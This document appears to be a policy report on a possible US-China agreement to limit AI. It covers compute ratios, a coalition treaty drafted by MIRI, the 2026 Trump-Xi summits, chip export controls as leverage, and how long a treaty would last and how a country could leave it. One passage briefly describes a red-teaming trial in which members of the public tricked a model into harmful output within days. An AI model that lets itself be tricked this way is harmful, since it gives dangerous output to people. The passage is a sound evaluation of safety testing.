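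China would have to accept limits while it is behind. Salib and Goldstein argue that it will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, which rules out a simple freeze. Some in China also suspect American motives. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, and hearing in reply that this had not ended well for the Soviet Union.

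If the only term were the ratio of American to Chinese compute, a deal would be possible when

lowest ratio the United States accepts ≤ highest ratio China accepts.

Both limits depend on what each government expects to happen without a deal. Suppose the United States expects a ten-to-one lead over China in 2030 and will accept no less than six to one, while China expects to narrow the gap to three to one and will accept no more than four to one. They can't agree. Optimism on both sides is enough to prevent a deal, even if one of them must be wrong. Fear of a catastrophe widens the range of ratios they would accept, because it makes both governments more willing to give something up. Payments or access to models can also make up for a ratio that one side dislikes.

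Middle powers want access to AI and a say in the rules. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu describes a worry in other countries that the US and China will strike a bargain without consulting them. Countries with essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, can bargain for a say. A country that only buys AI services may sign in return for access alone, but it will have little influence if the US and China later change the terms.

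### An agreement without every country

An agreement might not need all of these countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed MIRI's treaty, argues that a coalition could stop anyone from building superintelligence if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for outsiders to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders also couldn't rent the members' machines, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out.

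The coalition would use rewards and penalties to persuade other countries to join. Members could use the coalition's clusters for beneficial work, and rich members would pay much of the early cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on materials for their AI industry. The import bans are partly meant to stop foreign developers with no safety rules to follow from undercutting members' companies. Companies that were undercut would lobby their governments to leave the coalition.

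Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement, where even a few could make a big difference to a small programme. The draft would therefore forbid members and their citizens to fund, host, supervise or teach banned research anywhere. People who broke this rule abroad would risk arrest, while former AI developers could get paid jobs in safer research.

If a project outside the coalition seemed to be heading for superintelligence, the coalition would first impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries deal with dangerous programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Nuclear non-proliferation can survive a failure like that, but the team believes that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

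The agreement would also require that very few chips remain outside the coalition. About 82% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. If the world's stock is 20 million H100e, the other 18% is 3.6 million H100e, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in under two days at 50% utilisation. Even 1% of the stock could repeat it in 29 days, and could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half. The team accepts that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips has to join.

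China has to sign. The team's claim about chipmaking assumes that China is a member, and if it stayed out, its factories could supply any other state that refused to sign. A coalition could probably start without most small states, but it would still depend on a bargain between the United States and China.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The official statements on the Beijing summit do not support some news aggregators' description of its result as a signed AI safety pact. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote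 AI development governance* notes that this confirmed earlier remarks by Bessent. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, farm goods, minerals and new boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI.

Expectations for the dialogue were modest. In July, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements with strong enforcement were probably not possible yet. Sheehan recommended "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two exchange some methods. For example, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If each side knew more about the other's precautions, it would have less reason to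 assume the worst.

In September the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days before the Washington summit, and that the talks did not cover controls on chip exports.

At the summit, the two presidents agreed to the incident channel and to a regular dialogue, with the next exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China confirmed the channel and the dialogue in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but kept the term AI. Neither government announced any limit on chips,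 training or research. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the U.S. and Chinese governments have not made clear how serious an incident must be before they use the channel, or what they would tell each other. Berkowitz adds that some people compare the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". That hotline opened in 1963, nine years before the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their missiles.

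Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a New York speech in November. The two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents, but they had not committed to slowing AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also mentions a joint action plan, but the plan covers relations between the two countries as a whole. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,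 Bessent says* (2026).

This covers more decisions than an earlier agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). But requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring them to be in control. Large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

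### Chips as the price of a deal

American officials kept export controls out of the September talks, but Salib and Goldstein argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten to "throttle" trade with China to get a mutual slowdown. Such a threat would give China a reason to sign only if China believed that the United States would carry it out. China would also have to believe that the restrictions would ease after a deal, since signing would otherwise bring it no relief from them.

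Estimates from the research firm Rhodium Group give an idea of how much the threat might be worth. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two American policies:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
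| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and rented compute | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Suppose the United States offered a treaty that fixed the ratio at seven to one. China would be better off signing if it expected 17 to one otherwise, but worse off if it expected five to one. The threat of a higher ratio therefore gives the United States a lot of leverage only if China's leaders doubt their chip industry. Their reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 suggests that they either have some confidence in that industry or will make large sacrifices to build it up. The leverage will shrink as Chinese factories improve.

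China can restrict trade too. In May it promised to address American shortages of rare earths and other minerals, including yttrium and neodymium, but in September the White House was still trying to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to either policy. A throttling campaign could therefore end in a truce over minerals and chips that is unrelated to AI safety.

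So far the United States has traded access to chips for other things. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 it let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December the United States approved sales of the more capable H200. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) objects that the United States got little in return and that China didn't want the chips.

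Chinese companies seem to want H200 chips more than their government does. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that the companies had ordered more than 2 million. If all of those arrived, Chinese companies' compute holdings would roughly triple from their level at the end of 2025. If American holdings stayed the same, the American lead, counting compute by where its owner is headquartered, would fall from 15 to one to about five to one. That would be a very large concession to make without getting any limits or inspections in exchange.

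AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own chips, so that the American advantage stays at a fixed, favourable level. This would be somewhat like a ratio treaty that the United States ran alone. It might also give negotiators a starting point, since the United States could offer China a better ratio if China accepted inspectors.

By December 2026 the debate in Washington was about whether to tighten the controls instead. Much of it concerned "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes one camp, including Anthropic, that thinks full self-improvement could give the leader a decisive advantage. In this view the United States can safely slow its own development only if it also slows China's. The other camp includes Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November. It thinks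 tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

The government had just moved towards the first camp. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that stopped Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres. It also required licences for chip exports to five more countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

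Tighter controls give the United States more to offer in a negotiation, but they also make a deal less necessary for those who would slow China with controls alone. This group wants to keep the controls indefinitely, while those who use them as leverage have to be ready to give them up. China can't easily tell which group it is dealing with, so an American offer to relax the controls is less believable.

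Sheehan and Thorbecke oppose this kind of trade. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China only wants to exchange safety work for looser chip controls, because half-hearted safety work won't succeed. This is a good argument about testing, since a reluctant regulator can run tests that find nothing. It applies less to a limit on chips, because inspectors can count a country's chips whatever its reasons for signing. But letting China have more chips in exchange for a limit would shorten the time others had to respond if China broke the agreement.

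### How long an agreement would last

A government may be more willing to sign if it knows when and how the limits will end. Finke's July 2026 survey of treaties covered agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None set out specific conditions that would end the treaty, and most only explained how a dissatisfied party could leave. An agreement to limit AI needs such conditions because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

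Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the training cap by one step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Four criteria apply to both. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the parties should relax the limits only when the danger has really fallen. A good condition should also leave governments enough sovereignty to get out if their view of AI changes, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks the criteria in that order and grades seven approaches:

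| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
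| A new body sets the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask experts whether AI had become safe enough, though a government might disagree with them about which dangers matter. The parties could instead require a capable model that testers can't trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on ten test cases and none succeeded on all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A model could therefore pass an official test and still be tricked soon after release.

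A record without incidents is easier to check but is weaker evidence that the limits can be lifted safely, because models above the cap could be harmful even if those below it are not. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

A fixed time limit is the simplest option and has been common in arms control. Its main weakness is that companies can prepare for its end. If an agreement capped only training, and compute kept growing and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, then after five years the world would have about 120 times as much compute, and developers would need about 1/240 as many FLOP for the same result. Together, these would be equivalent to nearly 29,000 times the original compute. Restrictions on research would reduce the figure, but the growth in chips alone could still allow a very abrupt jump in training when the agreement ended.

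Finke would raise the cap gradually to avoid a sudden jump. If the parties started at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and raised it tenfold each year, they would reach the size of the Grok 4 run in about two years and eight months. They could stop at any step if the models became dangerous.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. At the start, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or end it.

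This design borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study the damage to the ozone layer before they accepted any binding cuts. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the limits on AI from the first day and leave only the exit conditions for later.

The plan lets countries sign before they agree on what safe AI would look like, which may take years. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, any party that wants to race can refuse both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could approve the next phase if unanimity seems unlikely. Negotiators could also make the limits continue unless the parties voted to lift them, though governments would then give up more control by signing.

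### Leaving early

Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main example is a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to train a model at the limit. Members would then need time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build. The notice period would be fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites had longer ones. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

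Past treaties suggest that such clauses don't keep a determined state in an agreement for long. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Many countries still don't recognise that withdrawal. Russia accused the United States of violating New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and suspended its own participation before the treaty expired. A notice period can still give the other parties time to prepare if the departing state respects it.

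The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft is much stricter. A country that left would have 12 months to help make its large chip clusters and other dangerous assets harmless, and other members could still act against it later if it raced for superintelligence. Disabling those assets would remove most of the advantage of leaving, but the departing country would have to cooperate. A government that left because it feared its rival would be unlikely to disable its own data centres first, and trying to force a nuclear power to do so could start a war.

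The consequences of a withdrawal also depend on who leaves. After Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty, the limits ended for everyone. An AI agreement could keep its limits if a small country left, but if either the United States or China withdrew, the other would be very unlikely to stay bound.

Withdrawal would be harder to deal with if the agreement had shared compute. Suppose the United States had stayed at 75 units of compute while China grew from 15 to 45, which would narrow the US lead from 5:1 to 5:3. If China then left and got no more chips, the United States would need nearly 14 months to regain its 5:1 lead at the world's recent growth rate. If Chinese factories could increase the country's stock by 50% a year, regaining the lead would take two years. If they could increase it at the same rate as the US stock grew, the United States would never regain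 that lead. Four months' notice would help little, particularly if the limits still applied during those months.

Rented machine time and licences for sealed chips could end on the day a withdrawal took effect, but the departing country would still have its ordinary chips. A treaty could require it to return those it had received. American nuclear cooperation agreements similarly let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the recipient tests a nuclear device or ends international inspections. But the supplier would still have to collect the chips from buildings that the other country's police and army controlled.

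Delivering the chips in stages would be more practical. If the agreement promised China 30 extra units over three years, ten a year, and China left after the first year, it would have only ten. The United States could also stop deliveries early, for example after a change of president, so China would want something in return for each stage of its own compliance. Smaller stages would limit what either side could lose, but they would leave China behind for longer. China's unwillingness to stay behind is one of the main obstacles to a deal.
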